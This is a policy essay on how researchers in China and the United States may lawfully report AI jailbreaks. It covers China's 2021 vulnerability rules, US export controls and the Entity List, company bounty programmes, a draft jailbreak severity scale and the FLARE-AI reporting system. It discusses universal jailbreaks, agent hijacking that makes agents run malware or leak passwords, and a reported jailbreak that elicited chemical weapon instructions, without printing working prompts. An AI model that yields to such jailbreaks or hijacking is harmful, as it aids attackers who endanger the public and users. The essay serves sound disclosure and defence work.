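Chinese rules from 2021 forbid a researcher in Shanghai to send an unpublished software flaw to an American clearing house. American rules, which grew out of a 2013 international agreement and took their present form in 2022, may forbid a researcher in Boston to send technical details of such a flaw to Z.ai. It is unsettled whether either country's rules cover jailbreaks, because both governments wrote them with ordinary software in mind.

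### China's 2021 rules

On 12 July 2021, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, internet regulator and police ministry jointly issued rules on security vulnerabilities in "network products". The rules took effect on 1 September. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), by two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, groups the duties by who must carry them out.

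| Who | Duty to report to the industry ministry | Other main duties |
|---|---|---|
| The product's provider | Within two days | Check and fix the flaw, and warn suppliers and users who are affected |
| A network operator, such as a company running a website | None | Check and repair its own systems promptly |
| Anyone who looks for, collects or publishes flaws | None | Observe the limits on publishing flaws and sending them abroad |

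A provider that ignores an order to comply risks a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000).

Researchers may not publish a flaw until the provider has taken steps to fix it. If they think the public needs to know sooner, they must assess the flaw jointly with the provider and report to the industry and police ministries, which then handle publication. When researchers publish, they must include advice on protection, leave out attack tools and not exaggerate the danger. They need the police ministry's approval to publish during major national events. Duan and Xie also list a ban on publishing details of flaws in systems that an operator is currently running, and they list no exception for flaws the operator has fixed.

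Researchers also may not give unpublished information about a flaw to any overseas organisation or person except the product's provider. This bars them from sending it to a foreign clearing house or a co-author at a foreign university. The rule therefore blocks more than *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (Schneier, 2021) suggests when it says the rule "just blocks the cyber-arms trade", since a researcher can still tell a foreign manufacturer.

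English-language accounts disagree about whether researchers must also report to the government. Schneier wrote that anyone in China who finds a vulnerability must do so, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) says that the duty covers researchers as well as companies. According to Duan and Xie, the rules only encourage researchers to report to the ministry. The accounts also disagree about the rule against collecting, selling or publishing information about flaws. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* presents it as a complete ban, which would outlaw vulnerability research altogether. Duan and Xie's version bans these activities only when they are done unlawfully. Their reading is more convincing, because the rules set detailed conditions for publishing, which would make no sense if all publishing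 were illegal.

The disagreement hardly matters for a Chinese product, because a researcher has to work with the provider before publishing, and the provider has to tell the ministry within two days. According to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), the ministry then shares the report with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team. CNCERT/CC runs a database whose partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Microsoft has said the rules "likely" led Chinese hacking groups to use more previously unknown flaws, though Cary and Del Rosso caution that Microsoft had less than a year of data.

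The law firm Linklaters' *US-China Tech* (2022) concludes that the Chinese rules cover foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries but do not seem to apply to companies registered abroad. If a researcher in Shanghai reports a flaw only to a developer in San Francisco, nobody is clearly obliged to tell the ministry.

### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

In late November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains it. Log4j is a free component that records events inside other programs, and an enormous number of programs contain it. The flaw let attackers take control of machines running Log4j. The following month, China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not reported the flaw to the ministry.

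Alibaba Cloud had not broken the ban on sending flaws abroad, since Apache was the provider. Cary and Del Rosso infer from the episode that researchers who find flaws in other companies' code "seem" to have a duty to report them after all. The text of the rules fits better with a duty that Alibaba Cloud had as a provider itself. It very likely used Log4j in its own products, and so would have had two days to report the flaw. The ministry withdrew a partnership instead of imposing one of the fines in the rules, so the episode does not establish which duty the company had breached.

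A cautious Chinese laboratory would probably tell the ministry anyway. Large companies and state-backed institutes could lose partnerships and funding, and Alibaba Cloud lost a partnership after making a report that the rules allowed.

The 2021 rules are still in force, and *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists them among China's current cybersecurity regulations. China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. The most notable changes, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), concern state support for AI, including work to make AI programs more secure. Chinese authorities do not appear to have issued guidance on reporting flaws in AI models.

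### The American export rules

The Commerce Department used the Export Administration Regulations to order Anthropic to keep foreigners off Fable 5. These regulations control goods, software and "technology", which means technical information. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes information that anyone can get and pass on freely, and posting it on a public website is enough to qualify. It also excludes a draft that the author sends to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or conference organisers with the intention of publishing it. A Chinese researcher who sent such a draft to a foreign co-author could be breaking China's 2021 rules.

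The rules for unpublished information about hacking are more complicated. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, added controls related to "intrusion software". Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States* traces them to concern that repressive governments were using such products to spy on dissidents and reporters. Security companies objected to the first American draft because people who fix flaws exchange much the same information as people who exploit them. In 2017, the United States obtained an exclusion for vulnerability disclosure from the group, according to a Commerce Department rule on govinfo.

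According to the *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, the control list covers tools made for creating, delivering or commanding intrusion software, and the know-how for developing it. The list does not cover exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw, or the discovery of flaws. It also excludes know-how shared for the purpose of fixing a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, such as software developers, emergency response teams and bug bounty organisers. The bureau says a researcher does not need permission to send an exploit privately to a foreign vendor.

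The exclusion does not cover sending the controlled tools to a Chinese government body, which requires a licence even if the purpose is to report a flaw. It also does not cover sharing know-how with researchers who have no part in the repair, although the bureau adds that most information about flaws is not controlled. A second note to the controls, reproduced in Akin Gump's *New Controls on Cybersecurity Items*, still lets governments check that a claimed disclosure is genuine.

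Linklaters takes a much stricter view, saying that an American company needs a licence before it can alert a Chinese partner with any state ownership to a flaw in its own products. This seems to conflict with the bureau's statement that information about discovering a flaw is not controlled, but the strict reading is common enough to have practical effects. Microsoft warned that the licensing requirements were "so complex and burdensome" that they would discourage cooperation on security, and a lawyer advising a nervous company may well choose the less risky reading.

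### Is a jailbreak covered at all?

"Network product" is the easier term in the Chinese rules to apply to AI models. Linklaters quotes a definition that includes software and systems for collecting, storing and processing information. A chatbot clearly fits, and a file of downloadable weights probably does once someone builds it into a service.

Whether a jailbreak is a "vulnerability" is harder to settle. Like an ordinary exploit, it defeats a protection that the developer put there on purpose, but it usually gives the attacker no control over anyone's computer and no access to anyone's data. DeepSeek took the second view in its 2025 statement to CERT/CC. If every jailbreak counted as a vulnerability, Chinese law would require DeepSeek to report each one within two days of learning about it, including the ones that circulate on social media. That would give any Chinese developer a motive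 to avoid the word, though nothing suggests that this was DeepSeek's reason.

Chinese practice is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Teams in Beijing and Shanghai have published jailbreak results for dozens of Chinese models, apparently without trouble, but the largest of these studies used jailbreak methods that were already public.

One question under American law is whether a jailbreak is intrusion software. Intrusion software must be designed to evade monitoring tools or defeat the protections of a computer or network-capable device, and it must also extract or alter data or change how a program runs. A paragraph of text that persuades a chatbot to explain a dangerous procedure is hardly software, and the protection it defeats belongs to the model, not the device. (The bureau's FAQs do discuss "jailbreaking", but the term there refers to removing the restrictions on a mobile phone.)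 Even if a jailbreak qualified, it would be treated like an exploit, which is not on the control list. A program that generates jailbreaks automatically would be more likely to be controlled, since the list does cover tools for creating intrusion software, but publishing the program would take it outside the rules.

The other question is whether a report about a jailbreak is "technology", which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as information necessary for activities such as developing, producing, using or repairing an item. Under the bureau's *Part 734*, the export rules do not cover information that falls outside this definition. The text of a jailbreak seems not to meet the definition, because nobody needs it to build or run a chatbot. A long report that diagnoses why a safeguard failed and suggests how to retrain the model comes closer to meeting it, since the report's purpose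 is to help with a repair.

Neither government appears to have ruled on whether its laws on sending flaw reports abroad cover jailbreaks or agent hijacking. Agent hijacking is more likely to be covered than a jailbreak in both countries, because a hijacked agent can run malware or hand over a user's passwords. DeepSeek's open database and the flaw in its login system were clearly ordinary vulnerabilities.

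### A researcher in Shanghai

Suppose a researcher at a Shanghai university finds a new jailbreak that works on both a closed American model and a Chinese one. The table shows whom the researcher could tell under the 2021 rules.

| Recipient | If a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese developer | Allowed, and the developer must then tell the ministry within two days | Allowed |
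| The American developer | Allowed as a report on its own model, but unclear because the jailbreak also works on the Chinese one | Allowed |
| A US clearing house such as CERT/CC | Forbidden before publication | Allowed |
| The public | Only after the developers have acted, and without an attack tool | Allowed |

The exception for providers applies to each product separately, and the American developer provides only one of the two, so sending it the jailbreak also gives a foreign company an unpublished attack on a Chinese product. The researcher could leave the Chinese model out of the report, but the American company could discover the connection in minutes by trying the jailbreak on that model. A strict official could call the report a breach, but a sensible one would see that this reading would prevent the researcher from reporting any widely shared flaw to a foreign company, which is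 what the exception exists to allow.

The ban covers only recipients overseas, so it does not stop a researcher from telling the Chinese developer. But doing so starts that developer's two-day deadline, after which the ministry and its partners may hold a working attack on the American model. To give the American developer a chance to fix the flaw before then, the researcher should tell it first, or at least on the same day. The order matters only if both models have the flaw.

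The Chinese rules prohibit sending the report to CERT/CC before publication, because it is an overseas organisation that coordinates repairs but provides neither product. American law, by contrast, treats coordinators as proper recipients. The American developer could still forward the report to CERT/CC, since the Chinese rules do not seem to bind companies registered abroad. Some developers hire an outside company to receive flaw reports, and the Chinese rules also leave open whether such a contractor counts as the "provider".

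Before publishing, the researcher would have to wait for the Chinese developer to take steps to fix the jailbreak, and presumably for the American one too. It is unclear what would count as a fix. If "taking steps" means releasing a safer version, the developer could delay publication by not releasing one. If a filter on the developer's own service is enough, the researcher could publish while everyone running a private copy was still exposed. If the researcher tested the Chinese company's live service instead of the downloaded weights, the ban on publishing details of flaws in systems that an operator is running may also apply.

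Collaborating with researchers abroad would carry legal risk. *Internal Safety Collapse*, for example, had authors in Australia and Shanghai. If their finding counted as a vulnerability and someone in Shanghai made it, sharing it with a colleague in Australia before publication could have broken Chinese rules. There is no sign that anyone objected, which again suggests that the authorities either do not treat such findings as vulnerabilities or have not considered the matter.

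The penalties are modest for a company but not for an individual. An organisation that researches flaws faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, and the person responsible up to 50,000. Duan and Xie list fines of up to 1 million yuan and up to 15 days' detention in serious cases for other people who unlawfully publish information about flaws.

### A researcher in Boston

Suppose a researcher at a Boston university finds a jailbreak in an open-weight model from Z.ai and wants to warn the company privately. Z.ai is on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations it considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security added the company on 16 January 2025 under its legal name, Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, along with nine related companies (Federal Register, 2025). The bureau said their AI research was advancing China's military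 modernisation. Digital Policy Alert's *BIS amendment to the Entity List in the Export Administration Regulations* records the listing as in force.

1. Sending Z.ai anything "subject to" the export rules requires a licence, and the bureau will presumptively refuse one. This applies even to the least sensitive items, a residual category called EAR99, which most foreign companies can receive without a licence.
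2. The exclusion for vulnerability disclosure does not remove that requirement. It takes know-how off the control list, but the bureau says that the know-how then "would likely be designated as EAR99". EAR99 information is still subject to the rules, so for Z.ai it still needs a licence.
3. The bureau's reassurance about writing to foreign vendors does not help much either. It does not mention vendors on the Entity List, and elsewhere in the same FAQs the bureau warns that the list can create a licence requirement where none would otherwise exist.
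4. The researcher therefore needs an argument that the report is outside the export rules altogether, either because it is not "technology" or because it is published.

In 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its restrictions on the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei but permanently exempted certain cybersecurity research and vulnerability disclosure (*Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List*, 2020). *Commerce Tightens Huawei Restrictions, Aims to Close Loopholes* explains that the exemption lets people tell Huawei about flaws in its equipment as part of work to keep existing networks secure. Z.ai's Entity List entry has no such exemption. The bureau evidently believed in 2020 that reporting a flaw to a listed company could require a licence, since the exemption would otherwise have been unnecessary.

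So private notice, though safer, carries a legal risk that publication does not. If the Boston researcher posts the complete jailbreak on a public website, it is published and the export rules do not apply, even though Z.ai and any interested criminal can read it. If the researcher emails the same text only to Z.ai's security team, the rules may apply.

The risk is probably small. The researcher's best argument is that a jailbreak isn't "technology". Anyone who tries a jailbreak on Z.ai's hosted service sends the text to Z.ai's computers, so if the text alone were controlled, every such test would already be an unlicensed export, which the bureau is very unlikely to have intended. A plain description of the problem is therefore safer than a detailed diagnosis, and much safer than an attached program, because software can be subject to the rules even if it isn't "technology".

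University researchers can also cite the Code of Federal Regulations' *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023), which excludes the results of fundamental research from the export rules if the researcher intends to publish them. An advance copy of a forthcoming paper should therefore be safe to send. But careful researchers usually leave out the working jailbreak, which Z.ai would need most, and the exclusion doesn't cover material they don't intend to publish.

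The researcher has some safer options. One is to tell an American cloud company that hosts the model. This sends nothing to Z.ai, and the host can add a filter, though it can't correct Z.ai's next release. The researcher could also ask the bureau for a formal opinion, which would take time but might settle the matter for everyone else. A better solution would be for the bureau to give Z.ai's entry an exemption like Huawei's, but worded to include safety flaws in AI models, because Huawei's emphasizes working networks and might not cover a jailbreak.

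A real argument against such an exemption is that Z.ai would have to pass any report that counted as a vulnerability to the industry ministry within two days, which could give the Chinese state an attack that also works on American models. The researcher could reduce that danger by first testing the jailbreak on American models and warning their developers. If the jailbreak works only on Z.ai's model, the Chinese government would learn little except that the model needs fixing.

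Putting a company on the US Entity List can also reduce the flow of reports in the other direction. Cary and Del Rosso cite an earlier Atlantic Council study, *Dragon Tails* (2022), which found that Chinese companies reported significantly fewer vulnerabilities after the United States listed them. Those reports had helped secure products used worldwide.

### Government review before publication

American export law does not generally require researchers to show attack research to the government before publishing it. In December 2026, however, the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause one kind of attack research, their work on cryptography, and to leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), on the news site Digg, relays the *New York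 Times* report of the request.

This research concerned weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects banking, messages and software updates, rather than in AI models. The companies had already told the government what they had found. On 5 December they published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

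*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argues for careful disclosure without a slowdown. Goldwasser wrote that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. This is a strong objection to a pause, which would bind two American companies while researchers elsewhere continued. If someone else found the same weakness, the pause would only have delayed the search for a replacement.

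This objection is weaker against withholding a particular result temporarily. Replacing a widely used encryption method can take years because everyone who relies on it has to change their systems, whereas a developer can often block a known jailbreak on its own service within days. A long private period is therefore easier to justify for cryptography than for jailbreaks, if the people who have to change their systems learn of the weakness during that period.

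Many of those people are outside the United States. The NSA protects American government systems but also breaks into foreign ones, and knowing about an unpublished weakness in encryption helps it do both. A European bank or a Chinese software company would have much the same reason to distrust a private NSA review as an American developer has to distrust a report to China's industry ministry.

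## How AI companies receive jailbreak reports from outside

A researcher who may lawfully send a jailbreak abroad still needs someone at the developer to accept it. Most AI companies that take reports built their channels for ordinary software flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a paper at the 2026 USENIX Security conference, examined the published policies of 264 companies that make AI products. As of August 2025, 36% had no public reporting channel, and only 18% mentioned flaws specific to AI. Eleven companies mentioned jailbreaks, and eight of those excluded them.

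The leading developers mostly handle jailbreaks outside their main security programmes, if at all. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Company | Route for a jailbreak report | Reward | Secrecy terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN bounty, for admitted testers | Yes | Cover even fixed jailbreaks |
| Anthropic | Open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | No | Finder agrees a publication date with Anthropic |
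| Anthropic | Email, for other jailbreaks | None offered | None specific to jailbreaks |
| OpenAI | CBRN bounty, for admitted testers | Yes | Cover prompts, answers, findings and messages |
| OpenAI | Web form for harmful content | No | None known |
| Google | Feedback button or legal complaint form in the product | No | None known |
| Meta | Bounty excludes jailbreaks | No | None known |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Email | No | None known |
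| DeepSeek | General security mailbox | No | None known |
| Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai | No published terms known | – | – |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who reviewed the American companies' reporting routes in August 2026, concluded that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. The Chinese companies have published even less about how to report one. Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai may have channels that foreign testers can't easily find.

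Anthropic has the most routes for reporting jailbreaks, and they are easy to confuse. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, gives one email address for jailbreaks, and its bug bounty terms, posted in May 2026, give another. Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 go to a separate programme on HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others, and CBRN jailbreaks have their own bounty.

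### Why most companies leave jailbreaks out

Piao and colleagues collected the reasons companies give for excluding AI flaws. Eight companies said the flaws had no demonstrable effect on security, seven that the model was behaving as expected, and five that nobody could reproduce the flaws reliably. Google says in its policy that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. OpenAI says in its policy that problems with a model are not standalone flaws it can fix directly.

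Someone who uses a jailbroken chatbot to plan an attack can harm people who have never used the product, even though Google is right that a jailbreak usually leaves other customers' accounts untouched. A bounty designed to protect the company and its customers does not address this harm. Companies are much more willing to accept reports of flaws that threaten their own property. Nine of the ten policies that mentioned model extraction, in which an outsider copies a model by studying its answers, accepted reports about it.

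A jailbreak can be hard to reproduce because the same request may work on one attempt and fail on the next. A finder can address this by reporting how many attempts they made, how many succeeded, and which version of the model they tested.

The objection that jailbreaks can't be fixed has some mathematical support. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published in June 2026 by the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt, so developers will never run out of jailbreaks to fix. That is a poor reason to refuse reports, since software companies accept reports of flaws even though their products will always have some.

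Google prefers to receive reports through its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and found a button for marking an answer as offensive or unsafe, with no acknowledgement afterwards. They also found a form for reporting illegal content, which warns that Google may take no action. Neither had a place to describe how a jailbreak worked, so Google would not learn from these reports how to prevent similar answers.

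SpaceXAI's bounty program directs people to report problems with its models by email. Barton-Cooper emailed a report of a universal jailbreak in October 2025, when the company was still called xAI. The report included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, among them redacted evidence of clear instructions for building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

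The company may still have acted on the report, but a finder who hears nothing can't know whether to wait, write again or warn others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to this silence, because a written record of a risk could later help someone prove negligence. Avoiding a personal reply would be a weak defence, though, when the automated reply already shows that the report arrived. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention understaffing and disorganization, which seem at least as likely.

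Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that pay for jailbreaks, did better than xAI and Google in *AI Security Leaderboard*. Four companies are too few to show that bounties caused the difference, and a company that spends heavily on safeguards is also more likely to pay people to attack them.

### Secrecy in the paid programmes

OpenAI and Anthropic choose who can join their CBRN bounties and require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under its terms, Anthropic bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that both companies grade submissions against criteria the researcher can't see.

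Anthropic used its early bounties for universal jailbreaks to test safeguards it had not yet released. In 2024, it offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk area. In 2025, it ran a similar programme on an updated version of its constitutional classifiers. Testing a filter before release lets the developer fix it before the public depends on it, and secrecy does outsiders little harm at that stage.

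Secrecy is also easy to defend while a jailbreak of a public model still works, since a terrorist could use it as readily as a researcher, but it is harder to defend once the company has fixed the jailbreak. The company could still justify secrecy on the grounds that the jailbreak may work on its competitors' models. Those competitors would then need to hear about it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that neither company's NDA clearly allows the finder to tell them.

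Anthropic's other terms are much less restrictive. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic asks anyone who finds a flaw affecting several companies to report it separately to each one, and in its bug bounty terms it promises that it "will never attempt to restrict such disclosures". Whether a researcher may warn OpenAI about a jailbreak of Claude could therefore depend on which Anthropic programme received the report first.

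The HackerOne programme for Fable 5 is the most open of Anthropic's formal programmes. Anthropic set it up after the US government's export order in June 2026. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak without signing an NDA. They can also report it to other affected companies, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. But Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions, so a researcher who wants to be paid still has to accept the secrecy of the CBRN bounty.

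Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two programmes to government pressure rather than the severity of the risks. Another possible reason is that publishing a software flaw helps defenders repair their systems, whereas most people can do little to protect themselves from a published guide to a biological weapon. That would justify keeping the text of a CBRN jailbreak secret for longer, but not permanently hiding that the jailbreak existed or how long the developer took to fix it.

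Under Anthropic's ordinary bug bounty, finders must wait for written confirmation before they publish, but the terms set no deadline for Anthropic to give it. A 45-day limit like CERT/CC's would prevent an indefinite wait.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that NDAs cover only harmful answers and complete prompts. Researchers could then describe their work in general terms after a fix or a fixed delay, and could tell governments and other affected developers at any time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want published grading criteria with a right of appeal, and bounties that run all year and cover more kinds of harm. The exception for governments would need more detail in an international programme, because an American developer may not want its testers to give a working jailbreak to China's industry ministry.

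### Safe harbour and limits by country

In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) trace the recent effort to win a safe harbour for AI researchers. They and their colleagues first argued that people who test AI in good faith deserved legal protection, and that coordinated disclosure should cover safety problems as well as security flaws. In 2024 they tried out a reporting procedure with hundreds of testers at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where an independent panel settled disputes over what counted as a flaw. Longpre and Appel then proposed a system for coordinated flaw reporting in 2025.

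According to Piao and colleagues, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws included safe-harbour terms by August 2025, compared with 18% of those that did not. But a safe harbour in a company's security policy may not protect someone who jailbreaks its model.

Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its policy, but that policy excludes adversarial testing of models. Its separate usage policy forbids jailbreaking without permission. A researcher who emails a jailbreak to Anthropic, as the company asks, may be admitting to a breach that the promise doesn't cover. The promise also doesn't rule out closing the researcher's account. Anthropic could remove most of this uncertainty by stating that it will neither sue nor ban anyone who reports a jailbreak promptly and does no harm with it.

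Some companies also limit who may take part. Piao and colleagues found such limits, often based on nationality or export controls, in 38% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws. Anthropic excludes people on American sanctions lists and residents of any country "sanctioned by the United States Government". The United States has no general embargo on China, but it has imposed sanctions on Chinese companies and officials, so a researcher in Beijing can't be sure whether that wording excludes them.

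Anthropic's bounty also requires researchers to open their test accounts with an email address from HackerOne and to label their requests with their HackerOne name. This helps the company tell testers from attackers. But Anthropic doesn't offer accounts in mainland China, so a researcher there can't comply without breaking another of its rules.

Foreign researchers may also want to know who else will see their reports. Under the bounty terms, Anthropic can share the details with third parties to get a flaw fixed, but it can't name the finder unless the finder consents or the law requires it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks. It would be sensible for Anthropic to state explicitly that the same limit on naming finders applies to those reports.

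### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Each developer grades jailbreaks by its own standards, so one company may rate a jailbreak critical when another would rate it minor. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
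|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The answers match or greatly speed up expert work | Public tools can already do the same |
| Breadth | The jailbreak works for many targets and kinds of attack | It works on only one software flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | The model does most of the work | The user needs skilled prompting and many attempts |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Finding it takes months, or a trusted finder keeps it secret |

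The sum of the scores determines which of five levels a jailbreak receives, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. One of Anthropic's examples of a CJS-4 jailbreak is a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many kinds of attack (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

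Assessors may raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it if a single answer reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another, or if the developer cannot stop it quickly. The last reason would apply to almost any jailbreak of an open-weight model.

The ban on lowering scores prevents a company from playing down an embarrassing result at the end of the process, but it offers less protection earlier if the same company sets the four scores.

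Discoverability is also hard to judge when a report crosses a border. A jailbreak that a trusted finder keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability. The draft doesn't specify whether the score should rise if a Chinese developer passes the jailbreak to the industry ministry or Anthropic passes it to American officials.

### How the same jailbreak loses severity

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, the Log4j flaw that an Alibaba Cloud engineer reported in 2021. In its example, someone jailbreaks an AI model that December and uses it to find the flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find Log4Shell at the time, so the jailbreak would have given an attacker a great deal. An attacker who used a jailbroken model to find Log4Shell today would gain nothing, because every scanner already detects it.

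Suppose, using invented figures, that a jailbreak scored 10 in 2021, with 4 points for capability gain and 6 from the other three axes. Today the same model behavior scores 0 for capability gain. Under the rules, scoring stops when this axis is 0, so the other 6 points don't count and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

This makes sense for a company deciding which jailbreak to fix first. It also means the score depends on which tasks the finder tries. A careful researcher may test a powerful jailbreak only on old, harmless flaws, and it would score zero for capability gain on the scale. The company should privately test the same jailbreak on harder tasks before accepting that score.

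The Amazon finding that led to the export order would probably rate CJS-0 on the evidence Anthropic published, because Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same work. That rating may be right, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which drafted the scale.

### Whose tools should set the baseline?

The capability score depends on what attackers can already use, which varies by country. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell their models in mainland China, while Kimi K2.7 is available everywhere.

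A jailbreak may look minor if the baseline includes every public model in the United States, even though it gives an attacker elsewhere something new. The same jailbreak may look serious if the baseline includes only models that people can legally use in China, although a determined attacker could buy access to an American model through a reseller. The best open-weight model would be a more consistent baseline because it is much the same everywhere and no government or company can withdraw it.

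With that baseline, each new Chinese open-weight release could lower the severity scores of jailbreaks in American models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, for example, can build complete software exploits. Once its weights were public, a jailbreak that let Fable 5 build exploits of similar difficulty would have added less to what attackers could already do, so its score would fall even though attackers in general had become more capable. The scale measures what one jailbreak adds, so officials would still need a separate measure of the overall danger.

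Developers have an interest in counting as many existing tools as possible, because a stronger baseline makes jailbreaks of their own models look less severe. For this reason, Resilient Cyber argues that an independent body should own the scale. It suggests OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance and is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The writer discloses being a founding member of that project.

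Resilient Cyber's list of the project's other founding members includes NIST, the NSA, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, but no Chinese organisation. A Chinese developer would have little reason to consider that group neutral. But the baseline requires little trust if whoever sets it names the reference tools, gives the date and publishes the test tasks that are safe to share. Testers in Shanghai or London could then repeat the comparison with the tools available to them and publish a second score if their results differ.

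A score also leaves out where people use the model. As Resilient Cyber points out, the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent with access to a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. Organisations that use a model would still have to judge that risk themselves.

### FLARE-AI

A common scale would help companies discuss a jailbreak, but the finder would still have to tell each of them about it. In June 2026, Longpre and colleagues proposed FLARE-AI, a system that prepares a single report and routes it to many recipients. They first audited 12 existing reporting systems, run by developers, security agencies and public databases of AI failures.

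The shortest form, OpenAI's on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, had 7 fields, while the longest, from the American research organisation MITRE, had 53. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Most forms identified the model only by name, although developers said they also needed to know the version and whether the finder had used a website, an API or another company's product. Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in the forms to notify a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

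FLARE-AI begins with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions follow. A reporter must complete six fields and can fill in up to about 30. By default the system doesn't store the report, so the reporter can download it and send it privately, or choose recipients from a list.

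CERT/CC is one possible recipient. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate responses to software flaws. CERT/CC's staff review the report, contact affected companies if warranted, and can publish a notice with a standard identification number. They can also look for the same weakness in products the finder didn't test.

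FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched on 1 July 2026. Zhu and colleagues said it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, and that they were still working on the other connections. Anyone reporting an urgent jailbreak would therefore be wise to contact the developer directly as well.

A complete system would have delivered Barton-Cooper's report to xAI and other affected companies in one step, but it would not have obliged any of them to act. Involving CERT/CC would help more, because a company that ignores a coordinator can expect a public notice.

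### Could a Chinese developer or researcher take part?

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, none of them Chinese, and acknowledge that they focused on North America and Europe. FLARE-AI accepts reports about any AI system, so an American can use it to report a flaw in Kimi or Qwen. But no Chinese developer is known to have agreed to receive reports through it.

A researcher in China could use FLARE-AI to write a report and download it without sending it to anyone. Sending it through the system would be riskier because the form preselects likely recipients, which can include CERT/CC or CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. If a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under China's 2021 rules, reporting it to either body before publication would be illegal. FLARE-AI could ask where the reporter lives and display a warning before any report leaves China.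 The form already stops reports about child sexual abuse material and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, so this check could be added at the same point.

Adding Chinese developers to the list would help them fix flaws their models share with American ones, but it would raise legal problems on both sides. An American may need an export licence to send technical details to Z.ai, even through a website. A Chinese developer that treated the report as a vulnerability would have to tell the industry ministry within two days. American companies might then object to including Chinese developers when a jailbreak also worked on American models.

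Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to go beyond routing and create an independent clearing house for jailbreaks. It would check submitters' identities, have outside experts grade the jailbreaks, and notify all affected developers and the relevant governments at the same time, under a limited embargo. The developers would fund the rewards. After the embargo, finders could publish with credit, and the clearing house would report how long each company took to fix its models.

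The essay doesn't say which governments would be relevant. If a jailbreak works on both Claude and Qwen, telling only the US government would make the clearing house look like an American security body, while telling both the US and Chinese governments would give each a working attack on the other country's models. It would be safer to send the jailbreak itself only to developers who can fix it. Governments could receive the severity score and a description of the harm, with exceptions for emergencies.

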